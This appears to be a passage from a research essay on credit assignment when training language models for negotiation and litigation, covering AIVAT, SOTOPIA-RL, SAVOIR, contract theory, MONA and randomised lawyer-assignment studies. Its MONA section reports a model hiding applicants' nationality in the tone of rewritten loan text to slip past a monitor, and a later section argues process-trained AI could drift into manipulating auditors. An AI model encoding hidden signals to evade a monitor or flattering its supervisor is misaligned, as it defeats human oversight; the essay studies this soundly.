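In the last position, Player 1 calls half the time and folds otherwise. Calling loses 5 chips and folding loses only the first chip, so the average result before that choice is −3. The corrections add up to 3.7 chips, which changes the result from −5 to −1.3.

Better estimates let the corrections remove more of the noise, but even with poor estimates the corrections don't bias the long-run average. When the dealer turned over the jack, the other possibilities were the second jack, a queen and a king. If the estimates after those cards are −1.4, +3.2 and −4.4, the four possible corrections are +0.4, +0.4, −4.2 and +3.4, which add up to zero. They would add up to zero for any other estimates too, because each correction is the average of the four estimates minus one of them.

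This argument requires the true probabilities, so AIVAT can't correct for an opponent whose strategy is unknown. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives this as the reason for leaving those terms out. In the example, player 1 expects to lose 3 chips after a raise and 1 after a check, so the estimate of −1.4 before player 2's raise would be right if player 2 raised 20% of the time. If player 2 really raises half the time, the true average is −2.0. A correction based on the 20% guess would then overstate player 1's result by an average of 0.6 chips each time play reached that point. AIVAT avoids this error by not correcting for the opponent's moves. The corrected result of −1.3 comes entirely from those moves, as player 2's check gained player 1 an estimated 0.3 chips and the raise lost player 1 an estimated 1.6.

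AIVAT measures how good a strategy is on average, so it treats the player's own random choices as luck. A trainer who wants to credit each action can use the same numbers with the sign reversed. The call left player 1 two chips worse off than its average choice in that position would have, and this difference, called the *advantage*, is the credit for calling. One hand gives only a noisy estimate of the advantage, because the calculation uses player 2's king, which player 1 couldn't see.

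### How much data the correction saves

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in which a program played itself. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a hand's result from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell just over tenfold. MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for the cards, reduced the standard deviation to 21.29. In Leduc hold'em, where the value function was almost perfect, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation.

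The poker company GTO Wizard has a more recent implementation, and it lets researchers test language models against its program. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that this implementation reduces variance about thirtyfold, so 5,000 hands are as informative as 150,000 uncorrected ones. Playing 150,000 hands with a leading language model would cost $10,500 to $45,000. The company's own figure is lower. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the implementation cuts standard deviation threefold and the number of hands needed tenfold.

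A thirtyfold reduction in the number of hands needed is plausible when the value function is good. Schmid reports that the poker program DeepStack beat a group of professionals by 492 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand over 44,852 hands, with a margin of error of 220. The AIVAT correction gave almost the same estimate, 486, with a margin of 40. Without it, reaching that precision would have taken about thirty times as many hands.

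But a precise result against one opponent only describes play against that opponent. The GTO Wizard program plays close to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, and it doesn't adapt. Provost and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock loses nothing on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but could be exploited by anyone who noticed the habit. The language models they tested were predictable in this way, and the benchmark doesn't penalise them for it.

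### When the value function is fitted to the results

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased allows any value function, but it assumes that the analyst chose the function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) broke this assumption using 10,000 published hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. They adjusted the value function to make the corrected results as consistent as possible. In those corrected results, all 14 players, including Pluribus, won more than two big blinds per hand. Poker players regard a tenth of a big blind per hand as an immense win rate, and the players can't all win, since one player's gain is another's loss. When Kim and Sandholm instead fitted the value function to a chosen conclusion, they could use the same hands to "prove" that each player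 had won and that each had lost.

On the same hands, knowing the player's strategy reduced the standard error far more than correcting for the cards alone. In raw chips, Pluribus lost 70 per hand, with a standard error of 88. Its developers, who had its strategy, used AIVAT and got a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm didn't have the strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. An existing method for this gave a standard error of 85, barely below the raw 88. They got it down to 75 by giving less weight to hands on which the value function was uncertain. They report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43%, but they are comparing it with an unweighted version of their own method, which did worse than the raw results. Compared with the raw results, the reduction is about 27%. The weighting can also introduce bias, though they estimate that it is small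 here.

In litigation, a trainer knows the probability of each word the policy writes and, if the court assigns judges by lottery, the probability of drawing each judge. AIVAT-style corrections could adjust for both. They couldn't adjust for opposing counsel's choices or the merits of the case, because those have no known probabilities. A trainer could still estimate how strong each case was and subtract that from the result. But a law firm that fits such estimates to the same verdicts it is explaining could make any of its lawyers look good, much as Kim and Sandholm could make any player look like a winner.

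### Dividing a dialogue's result among its utterances

Even repeated attempts at the same conversation stop being comparable after the first exchange. If a negotiator opens with a threat in one attempt and a compliment in another, the counterparty replies differently, so the negotiator's second turns respond to different situations. A trainer could branch the conversation at every turn and compare the continuations, but four options at each of 15 turns would produce more than a billion dialogues.

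Zhang and colleagues avoid branching by scoring every turn as it happens. Their model comforts a simulated user, and a second language model judges how far the user is from having their emotional needs met. The reward for a turn is the drop in that distance. If the distance goes from 10 to 8, then 9, then 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the total progress of 5. Their method, MICA, compares each turn's immediate reward with those of all the other turns in the group, compares its return with those of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts, and averages the two comparisons.

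Training with MICA raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B's score on EMPA, a test of emotional support, from 15.7 to 58.2. GRPO, which added the same turn scores into one number per dialogue, reached 28.2. A simpler method that kept the turns separate reached 50.3, so for this model most of MICA's advantage over GRPO came from keeping them separate. The gain was much smaller on two other tests of emotional understanding (from 51.5 to 54.2 and from 54.5 to 55.8), perhaps because the training environment was adapted from EMPA. Replacing the judge with either of two other language models changed the EMPA scores by less than three points. But MICA needs a judge that can score progress during the conversation, and a real negotiation or trial may give no such signal until the end.

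Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, start from the final result instead. They use SOTOPIA, an environment in which two language models act out social situations, such as selling furniture, with private goals. GPT-4o scores the finished dialogue from 0 to 10 on how well the model achieved its goal. A language model then reads the whole dialogue and gives each utterance a number between 0 and 1 for its contribution, and the reward for the utterance is

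$$r_t=G\times A(a_t,\tau)$$

where G is the final score, τ is the dialogue and A is the contribution. An utterance with a contribution of 0.5 in a dialogue that scored 8 therefore earns 4. A *reward model* learns to predict these numbers from the conversation up to that point, and the policy trains on its predictions.

How the credit was divided made a large difference. The policy first learned to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues, which gave it a goal score of 6.76 on 14 hard scenarios. Training that credited every utterance with the full result lowered the score to 5.61. Crediting a single utterance gave 6.64, and splitting the result into shares that add up to 1 gave 6.74. The only method that improved on imitation was scoring each utterance between 0 and 1 with no fixed total, which gave 7.21. Also crediting utterances for their contributions to the relationship and to the exchange of knowledge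 raised the score to 7.81.

It is less clear that the improvement came from identifying the utterances that achieved the goal. A policy trained only on contributions to the relationship scored 7.24 on the goal, about the same as the policy trained on contributions to the goal. The combined version also rescales each set of rewards using its lowest and highest values. If those values come from a single dialogue, as the formula suggests, G cancels out, and a failed dialogue produces the same rewards as a successful one with the same contributions.

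### Shapley values

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, replace the language model's opinion with a calculation from game theory. The *Shapley value* divides a joint result among the members of a team. It imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\Big(v(B_o\text{ and }i)-v(B_o)\Big)$$

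Here o is one of the n! orders in which the n utterances can be added to the dialogue, and B_o is the set of utterances added before utterance i in that order. For any set S of utterances, v(S) is the value of a dialogue that contains only those utterances. N is the set of all n utterances.

Feng and colleagues give an example with three utterances, which can join in six orders. The second utterance adds 1.2 when it joins first, which happens in two orders. It adds 0.8 when it joins after only the first utterance, 1.0 when it joins after only the third, and 0.6 in each of the two orders where it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.9. It adds less when it joins later because its contribution partly overlaps with those of the other utterances.

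The credit given to all the utterances adds up to v(N) − v(∅), the value of the full dialogue minus the value of one with no utterances. Two utterances that always add the same amount get the same credit, and an utterance that never adds anything gets none.

To find v(S), SAVOIR rebuilds the conversation using only the utterances in S and the partner's replies to them. Two language models then finish the conversation twice, and SAVOIR averages the scores. Ten utterances have 1,024 subsets, so the method samples at most 200 and estimates the Shapley values by regression. It then rescales the values to a range of 0 to 10. In a four-utterance example, the raw values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the dialogue's gain of 3, as Shapley values should. After rescaling, they are 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The last utterance helped a little but now gets no reward, and the rewards no longer add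 up to the gain.

With GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hard scenarios. Sotopia-RL scored 6.68 when Feng and colleagues reran it with the same computing limits, but Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for it, almost the same as SAVOIR's score. When each trained model talked to a copy of itself, SAVOIR scored 7.93 and the rerun Sotopia-RL scored 7.81. Against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL scored 6.54. SAVOIR's score was 10.7% lower against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Claude, and 17.8% lower against Gemini 3 Pro.

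Feng and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. Simulated continuations without Shapley values gave 6.89, and Shapley values with the dialogue's actual final score gave 6.96. The second figure is hard to interpret because, if every non-empty subset gets the final score of the whole dialogue, all the utterances have equal Shapley values, whether they are good or bad.

### Whether the credit is right

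A Shapley value divides v fairly but doesn't correct errors in v. Suppose a simulated buyer gives in to a threat that would make a real buyer walk away. SAVOIR would then credit the threat with a gain it would never produce with the real buyer, and more simulations would only make the wrong number more precise. Many of the shortened dialogues are also strange. One subset in the four-utterance example leaves out the offer that settled the matter but keeps the closing line, "Great, let's get started then", so its value depends on how a language model responds to a conversation that people would rarely have.

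In Sotopia-RL, the assumptions about persuasion come from the model that labels the utterances. If it rates politeness as persuasive, polite utterances get credit in successful dialogues whether or not they changed anything. The model is also given the dialogue's outcome, so it may credit whatever came before a successful deal, which is the risk of hindsight that the Supreme Court warned about in *Strickland*. Including the outcome was still useful for training, since labels that a model assigned without the rest of the conversation produced a goal score of only 6.69.

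Yu and colleagues found that different language models gave similar labels, with correlations above 0.7, and that the trained policy improved with five different partners and five different evaluators. These results make it unlikely that the policy had only learned one model's quirks. They are weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because language models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes about what persuades people.

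Human raters found less improvement than GPT-4o did. They scored an earlier method 5.41, the policy trained on contributions to the goal 5.80, and the full version 5.89. GPT-4o scored them 6.84, 7.21 and 7.81. The first gain is about the same in both sets of scores, but the second is 0.60 from GPT-4o and 0.09 from people. GPT-4o also helped set the rewards, so some of the second gain may reflect its own preferences.

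Five expert annotators preferred SAVOIR's division of credit in 67% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's in 16%, with moderate agreement. They judged which division looked fairer, and people can also be wrong about what changed a listener's mind. A more direct test would replace the credited utterance with an alternative in randomly chosen conversations with real people and measure whether the results changed. The test would need about 1,560 conversations with each version to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, the same number as in the earlier comparison of two policies.

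Even a method that correctly identifies which actions earned the result would reward some bad conduct. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. When it does, the method will give the claim a high score, and the policy will learn this behavior more efficiently than it would from the result alone.

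## What theory says about rewarding results or rewarding conduct

Employers face this problem when they pay salespeople. A salesperson's sales depend on effort and luck, and the employer sees only the total. Paying by sales encourages effort, but it also makes the salesperson's income depend on luck, and most people want extra pay for bearing that risk. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when adding a second, imperfect measure improves on a contract that pays by the result alone.

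### When a second signal is worth adding

Let x be the result, y the extra signal and e the worker's effort. The signal is worthless if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two parts:

$$f(x,y\mid e)=g(x\mid e)\,h(y\mid x)$$

The best contract uses a signal unless the signal adds no information about effort once you know the result. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*.

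Even an accurate newspaper report of a verdict fails the test, because it only repeats the verdict. The judge's past grant rate passes, even though the lawyer has no influence over it, because a win before a judge who grants 90% of such motions is weaker evidence of good work than a win before a judge who grants few. A check on whether the cited cases exist also passes, because careless lawyers sometimes win.

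Holmström's reason for using the signal doesn't carry over directly to AI. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring a worker brings no gain if the worker is indifferent to risk, because the employer can charge a fixed fee and let the worker keep the whole result. A policy trained to maximise its average reward is indifferent to risk in this sense, so nobody has to compensate it for bad luck. Noise still matters because it means the trainer needs more contests. The same test still applies, because a signal that adds no information beyond the result can't reduce that number either.

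### Comparing a result with other results

The principle also explains why it can be useful to judge one worker by another's results. Suppose a lawyer's result is

$$x=e+\theta+\varepsilon$$

where e is the quality of the work, θ is the judge's leniency and ε is the lawyer's own luck. A colleague's result before the same judge, y, contains the same θ. It says nothing about the first lawyer's work directly, but it helps to show how lenient the judge was. The best correction subtracts a fraction β of the amount by which the colleague's result exceeded expectations:

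$$\beta=\frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{\text{Var}(\theta)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If leniency has a variance of 8 and luck a variance of 1, then β is 8/9 and the correction cuts the noise variance from 9 to 1.9. Using the average of seven colleagues cuts it to 1.1.

This is *relative performance evaluation*. Investors use it when they compare a fund with a market index, and GRPO uses it when it compares several attempts at one task. But the comparison can also add noise. If leniency has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 8, the best correction subtracts one-ninth of the colleague's surplus and barely helps. Subtracting all of it would raise the noise variance from 9 to 16, because it would add the colleague's luck.

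*The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) notes that relative performance evaluation is generally absent in practice, although theory favors it. One possible reason is that workers can improve a relative score by undermining their colleagues. Separate attempts by a language model can't undermine one another, but a model scored on its margin over opposing counsel can raise its score by making the opponent's work worse.

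### Rewarding one part of the work

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to a broader view in which employees have several tasks. He and Paul Milgrom had set out the main difficulty with rewarding performance across several tasks in a 1991 paper. Suppose a lawyer has ten hours to divide between persuading the judge, which the firm can measure, and checking that the client understands the risks, which it can't. If both tasks are equally tiring, even a small bonus for persuasion gives the lawyer a reason to spend all ten hours on it. On a fixed salary, the lawyer has no reason to neglect either task. The best contract may therefore have weak incentives or none, even when the firm can measure one of the tasks very well.

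Effort doesn't limit a policy as it does a person, but persuasion and candour can still conflict, because a brief has limited space and a sentence may persuade the judge by being less candid. Training on wins rewards anything that persuades the judge, including good tactics that no rubric lists, but it doesn't reward honesty about a fact that nobody will check. A rubric can reward that honesty, but training on it encourages the policy to neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. Training for fewer steps, or penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point, is the equivalent of a weak incentive.

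### Noisy results against biased scores

Suppose a trainer wants to know how much better long briefs are than short ones. Each case gives an estimate of the difference from the results, which is right on average but has a noise variance of 9. A rubric gives an estimate with a variance of only 1, but it overrates long briefs by 0.5 every time. (If it overrated all briefs equally, the baseline would remove the error.) After n cases, the average squared errors are

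$$\text{results: }\frac{9}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{rubric: }\frac{1}{n}+0.25$$

The rubric is more accurate than the results with fewer than 32 cases, equally accurate at 32, and less accurate with more. This crossover equals the difference between the two variances divided by the square of the rubric's bias, so halving the bias to 0.25 would move it to 128 cases.

The trainer can also combine the two. If their random errors are independent, the best weighted average is more accurate than either:

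| Cases | Error from results | Error from rubric | Error from best mixture | Weight on rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 88% |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.2510 | 0.0087 | 3% |

To choose these weights, the trainer needs a rough idea of how large the rubric's bias is. (If its size and direction were both known, the trainer could simply subtract it.)

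On these numbers, a law firm with 20 past motions should rely mostly on the rubric, and a simulator that produces thousands of verdicts should rely on results. But the simulator probably uses one AI judge, or a few with similar biases, and those biases skew the results too, which may remove the main reason for preferring them. If the simulated judge overrates long briefs by 0.3, results become better than the rubric at 50 cases instead of 32. If it overrates them by 0.5 or more, the rubric is better however many verdicts the simulator produces.

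Treating the bias as fixed is also too optimistic, because training changes which briefs the policy writes. Suppose a grader is right on average but misjudges each brief by a stable amount, and both these errors and the briefs' true quality have a standard deviation of 1. If the policy writes eight briefs and keeps the one with the highest score, that brief will on average score 2.0 above the mean, half from quality and half from the grader's error. If it chooses from 1,000 briefs, quality and error each contribute about 2.3.

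Quality keeps rising in this example because errors and quality both follow bell curves with the same spread. If the grader greatly overrates a few unusual briefs, the highest scores will go mostly to those. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way, whether the stable error comes from a rubric or from a judge's taste, so a trainer can't avoid the problem just by switching between them.

### Whether results can teach individual steps

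*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) examines how much a trainer loses by recording only the total reward of each rollout instead of a reward for each step. The method estimates a score for every step by finding the scores whose sums best match the recorded totals. An ordinary training algorithm then uses these scores as if a supervisor had given them.

Suppose a negotiation has two steps, an opening and a close, and only the final result is scored. A high opening earns 7 with a firm close and 5 with a soft one. A modest opening earns 4 and 2 with the same closes. The high opening therefore adds 3 whichever close follows. The totals don't show how much of the 7 belongs to each step, but the trainer can still use them to choose the better opening.

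The fitted scores could still be wrong in ways that cancel, with too much credit for the opening and too little for the close. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors stay small on average if different histories lead to the same position and then continue in different ways, because the same continuation can't cancel a different error for each history. Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated value is

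$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here J is the policy's true average reward, Ĵ is the estimate from the fitted scores, H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Results are therefore almost as good as step scores, in that the number of extra rollouts they require grows only as a power of H. That number can still be large, since keeping the same guarantee for a contest twice as long takes eight times as many rollouts.

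The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, each fixed by the current position and action, and that the true reward function is among those considered. It also assumes that the rollouts are independent and come from one policy, and that C is not too large. C measures *coverage* and is the largest factor by which the new policy uses any action in any position more often than the old one did.

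Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two options in each of 12 rounds, and the new one always takes the first option. C is 2 if the position is just the round number, but 2¹², or 4,096, if the position includes everything said so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the position includes everything said so far for language models when each token counts as an action, because the model's context contains all the earlier text. In that case, the guarantee is much weaker for the systems that write briefs and negotiate in words.

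In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to a policy that gathers its own rollouts. They allow the result to be random, as long as its average equals the sum of the step rewards, and again find that results are almost as good as step rewards when coverage is manageable. But they also show that results may not be enough even in a short contest. They construct two-step contests in which the number of attempts needed to learn from results grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward function. With step rewards, it grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

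### How the signal about early steps fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies contests in which later events partly overwrite earlier ones. Suppose one step was either good or bad, and the initial statistical difference between the two possibilities is Δ². If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, then after k more steps the result contains at most η^kΔ². Telling the good step from the bad one by results alone requires

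$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\Delta^2}$$

results, where ε is the sum of the two error rates that the trainer will accept. Ignoring ε, results can't reliably judge steps more than ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps before the end, a distance that Emadi calls the *critical horizon*.

With a million results, η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps. If η falls to 0.7, the horizon drops to 32 steps. A trainer with 1,000 results and η = 0.7 could look back at most 13 steps, just enough to judge the opening of a twelve-round negotiation. With 100 results, the limit is six steps.

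A step whose signal has faded also has little effect on who wins. With 1,000 results and an evenly matched contest, a step at the horizon changes the chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points. Misjudging one such step therefore matters little to a trainer who cares only about winning, although many such errors could add up. It matters more to one who wants good work, because a careless opening is a fault even if later rounds make up for it.

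Emadi also finds that repeated attempts from the same starting point help less than they seem to, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts provide about as much information as five independent ones. This limits what a trainer can learn about cases in general from one case. The correlation matters less when comparing two briefs in the same case, because whatever affects both equally cancels out, as in relative performance evaluation.

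The remedy is to check the work partway through, ideally at even intervals if every step loses information at the same rate. But adding up the step scores can mislead. A process of 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, averages 99 correct steps but has only a 37% chance of getting every step right. The sum would be a reasonable guide to the quality of the paragraphs in a brief, but a poor guide to whether a lawyer met every filing deadline, because missing one can lose the case.

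Emadi's result assumes that a summary of the current position contains everything relevant to what happens next, that every step loses information, and that the two possibilities differ at only one step. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because Emadi says these processes fall outside the theorem's conditions and have a coverage factor that grows exponentially with length.

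Among adversarial contests, bargaining over price alone against a fixed simulated opponent comes closest to the conditions for learning from results, because a few numbers describe the position and many histories lead to the same position. A long argument in free text has much worse coverage. In real litigation, the assumption of independent rollouts under fixed rules also fails, because opposing counsel adapts, the judge's view is hidden, and each case has its own facts.

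The fading signal accurately describes small talk early in a negotiation, which later offers soon supersede, but not an admission in a court filing, which can decide a case just as strongly a year later. A trainer should therefore ask whether an early move can be undone, as well as how many steps follow it.

Jia and colleagues also show that a trainer can give each action a step reward equal to its advantage over the average choice without changing which policy is best. The trainer can estimate this advantage by replaying the contest from each step. But the estimate comes from the final results, so the step reward still reflects the taste of whoever decides the contest.

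### The safety case for judging conduct

Some researchers prefer process rewards because they don't want the policy to discover for itself whatever wins. *The spectrum* (2022), a statement by the AI research organisation Ought, argues that a trainer should judge an action by whether it makes sense in advance. Instead of learning from investment returns, for example, an AI business adviser could imitate decisions that a well-equipped supervisor endorsed beforehand.

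Ought gives two reasons for rewarding conduct. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, don't produce results in time to train on. And a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to corrupt the measure. Ought concedes that training a whole system on results will almost always do better on any one metric, so developers will be under pressure to train that way.

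*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a training method. It credits an action only with its immediate reward and a supervisor's forecast of how useful it will be, made without seeing what happens next. Later rewards don't count. The policy can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the supervisor at the time. Under *Strickland*, courts similarly judge lawyers' work by whether it was reasonable at the time.

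Suppose a model files a harmless-looking motion that will later make a misleading argument hard to check. If the model wins, an outcome reward credits both the motion and the argument. Under MONA, the motion earns nothing from the later win. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the supervisor's approval.

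They tested the method on simulated loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions depended on the difference. With MONA, changing the nationality had little effect, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

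Whether the hidden code appeared depended on whether the first step received credit for the final decision. The monitor had little effect. Ordinary training still produced the code in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty. The code also returned when they based approval on the result after a frozen copy of the model finished the task. Process rewards estimated from simulated continuations, as in SAVOIR, would lose MONA's protection for the same reason.

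The loan task had only two steps, while a real contest gives a policy many more ways to influence its supervisor. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A brief with one persuasive false statement can still earn approval if the supervisor doesn't notice that the statement is false.

### Conduct that only looks good

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, accepts that this kind of training removes the incentive for some dangerous long-term plans. But it argues that the resulting AI would care only about how its next step looks to an auditor, not whether its project succeeds. Such an AI designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent question or a waste of time, and the auditor would need to know a great deal about the design to tell which.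 To steer the project, the auditor would have to pick out the one useful proposal from thousands that look similar.

The essay also predicts that the AI's explanations will become more elaborate and gradually turn into manipulation, and into false statements where the auditor can't check. This is the same selection for a grader's errors as in the example of the eight briefs, except that the grader is a human supervisor. Supervising lawyers would be especially exposed, because the model's job is to write persuasively.

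Relying on a supervisor's foresight can also rule out good moves. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would probably not learn such a move. They answer that a supervisor can often recognise a good plan without being able to invent it, so the policy could still become better than its supervisor. They published the method in January 2025 but didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour. According to the essay, the method would probably greatly reduce the capability of much more powerful AI, but it may have no effect on the capability of the systems that existed when the essay appeared, or may even improve it.

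A trainer gives up less by relying on approval when the supervisor can better judge a step before seeing its effects. In mathematics, a competent reader can check whether one line follows from the last. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported encouraging results there, but warned that nobody knew how far they would extend to other fields. In advocacy, a step's quality depends partly on how an opponent and a judge will react. A supervisor can check in advance that a citation is real, but can only guess whether leading with it will persuade the judge.

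## What random assignment of lawyers and judges shows

Some courts assign cases by lottery or rota, which comes close to an experiment on real contests. Suppose two equally good lawyers handle a mix of strong cases, which win 70% of the time, and weak ones, which win 30%. If clients choose their lawyers, and the first lawyer gets 80% strong cases and the second gets 20%, their win rates will be 62% and 38%. If a clerk assigns the same cases by lot, both lawyers can expect to win 50%.

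In symbols, the gap between two lawyers' average results has three parts:

$$\bar x_A-\bar x_B=(q_A-q_B)+(\bar m_A-\bar m_B)+\varepsilon$$

Here q is what each lawyer adds, m̄ is the average merits of each lawyer's cases, and ε is chance. When clients and lawyers choose each other, the middle term remains no matter how many cases the researcher collects. Random assignment makes it zero on average, so it shrinks like any other chance error as cases accumulate. This holds even for features nobody recorded, such as how nervous a witness was, whereas statistical adjustment can use only recorded features.

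### Murder cases in Philadelphia

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) studied 3,157 people charged with murder in Philadelphia between 1994 and 2005 who could not afford a lawyer. A court clerk kept a log and sent every fifth defendant to the Defender Association, a nonprofit office of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. A defendant's place in the log had nothing to do with the evidence, so the assignment was close to random, though not strictly a lottery. Across 29 characteristics, including age, criminal record and neighbourhood, the differences between the two groups were consistent overall with chance.

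Many defendants then changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, only 59.2% of those sent to the defenders still had one, while 15.5% of the others had acquired one. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring choice back in, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by the clerk's original assignment and scaled up the difference. Of the defendants sent to appointed lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, against 19.5% of those sent to the defenders. Because the assignment changed the share with a defender by 43.7 percentage points, the effect of actually having one is

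$$\frac{26.2-19.5}{0.437}\approx 15.3\text{ points}$$

Economists call this method *instrumental variables*. The rota is the instrument, meaning that it affects the result only by changing who represents the defendant. After adjusting for the charges, the defendant's record and similar facts, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced life sentences by 16.1 percentage points, or 62%. Public defenders also cut murder convictions by 19% and expected time in prison by 24%.

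They then analysed the same defendants as most earlier studies had done, comparing people who had a defender with people who didn't and adjusting for what the files recorded. The answers were very different:

| Outcome | Average for those sent to appointed lawyers | Effect of a defender, using the rota | Effect of a defender, ignoring the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points | +1.1 points |
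| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points | −4.6 points |
| Average sentence | 20.9 years | −6.4 years | −1.9 years |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years | −0.7 years |

Ignoring the rota completely hides the effect on murder convictions and removes about 70% of the other effects. Adjusting for what the files recorded didn't fix this, because defendants sorted themselves between lawyers partly for reasons the files left out. Some of the sorting is visible. Defendants facing weapons charges were less likely to keep a public defender, and conflict-of-interest rules made the defenders give up cases involving their former clients. Anderson and Heaton suggest that a defendant's own ability may affect both the choice of lawyer and the quality of the case. A model trained on these files would learn that having a public defender makes almost no difference to a murder verdict.

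Sorting may not explain the whole gap between the columns, because the estimate based on the rota covers only defendants whose lawyer depended on it, and defenders may have helped those defendants more than others. The result for murder convictions is only just statistically significant with adjustments, and without them it is 5.1 points with a standard error of 5.7. The effect on life sentences is much more robust, at 15 to 21 points in every version, including one that compares codefendants in the same case. Anderson had worked in a unit of the Defender Association until 2004.

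San Francisco did not assign public defenders at random, and their clients differed substantially from those of appointed lawyers. Shemtov therefore compared codefendants, who share the same crime and police investigation. This removes much of the difference in the strength of their cases, though codefendants can still differ in how guilty they are.

### How much depends on the individual lawyer

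The federal courts also divide poor defendants between salaried public defenders and private lawyers paid by the hour. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) compared the two in about 50,000 cases from 51 districts where assignment appeared to be random. The expected sentence was nearly eight months longer with a private lawyer. Anderson and Heaton calculate from one of Iyengar's estimates that federal defenders shorten sentences by 16%, about half the 31% they found in Philadelphia murder cases. The effect may have been larger in Philadelphia because murder cases leave more for a lawyer to do, or because the city's system for paying appointed lawyers was unusually bad.

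Both studies compare groups of lawyers, but *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compares individuals, using 11,866 felony cases from the public defender's office in Las Vegas. Supervisors assigned 76 lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, and the court later filled those dates with cases as they came in. Overall, 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of lawyers at the 90th percentile of ability than for clients of those at the 10th.

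Some of that 14-point gap is luck. The lawyers averaged 156 cases each, few enough that chance alone would put about 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles if all of them were equally good. Removing that noise leaves a real gap of roughly 10 points. (Because variances add, the calculation is √(14² − 10²), not 14 − 10.) Abrams and Yoon's statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the lawyers were all alike, but ranking the 76 by their raw results would put many in the wrong place.

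Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, allowed for this noise. They studied 180 private lawyers in Travis County, Texas, who were assigned to defend 20,895 minor criminal charges from a rotating list. For each lawyer, they measured how often charges were dismissed compared with similar charges in the same court and month. They then moved each estimate towards the average, adjusting most for lawyers with few cases. A lawyer one standard deviation above the average raised the chance of dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 52.8%. The gap between lawyers at the 10th and 90th percentiles was 6 percentage points. This adjustment also narrows the spread of the estimates, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider.

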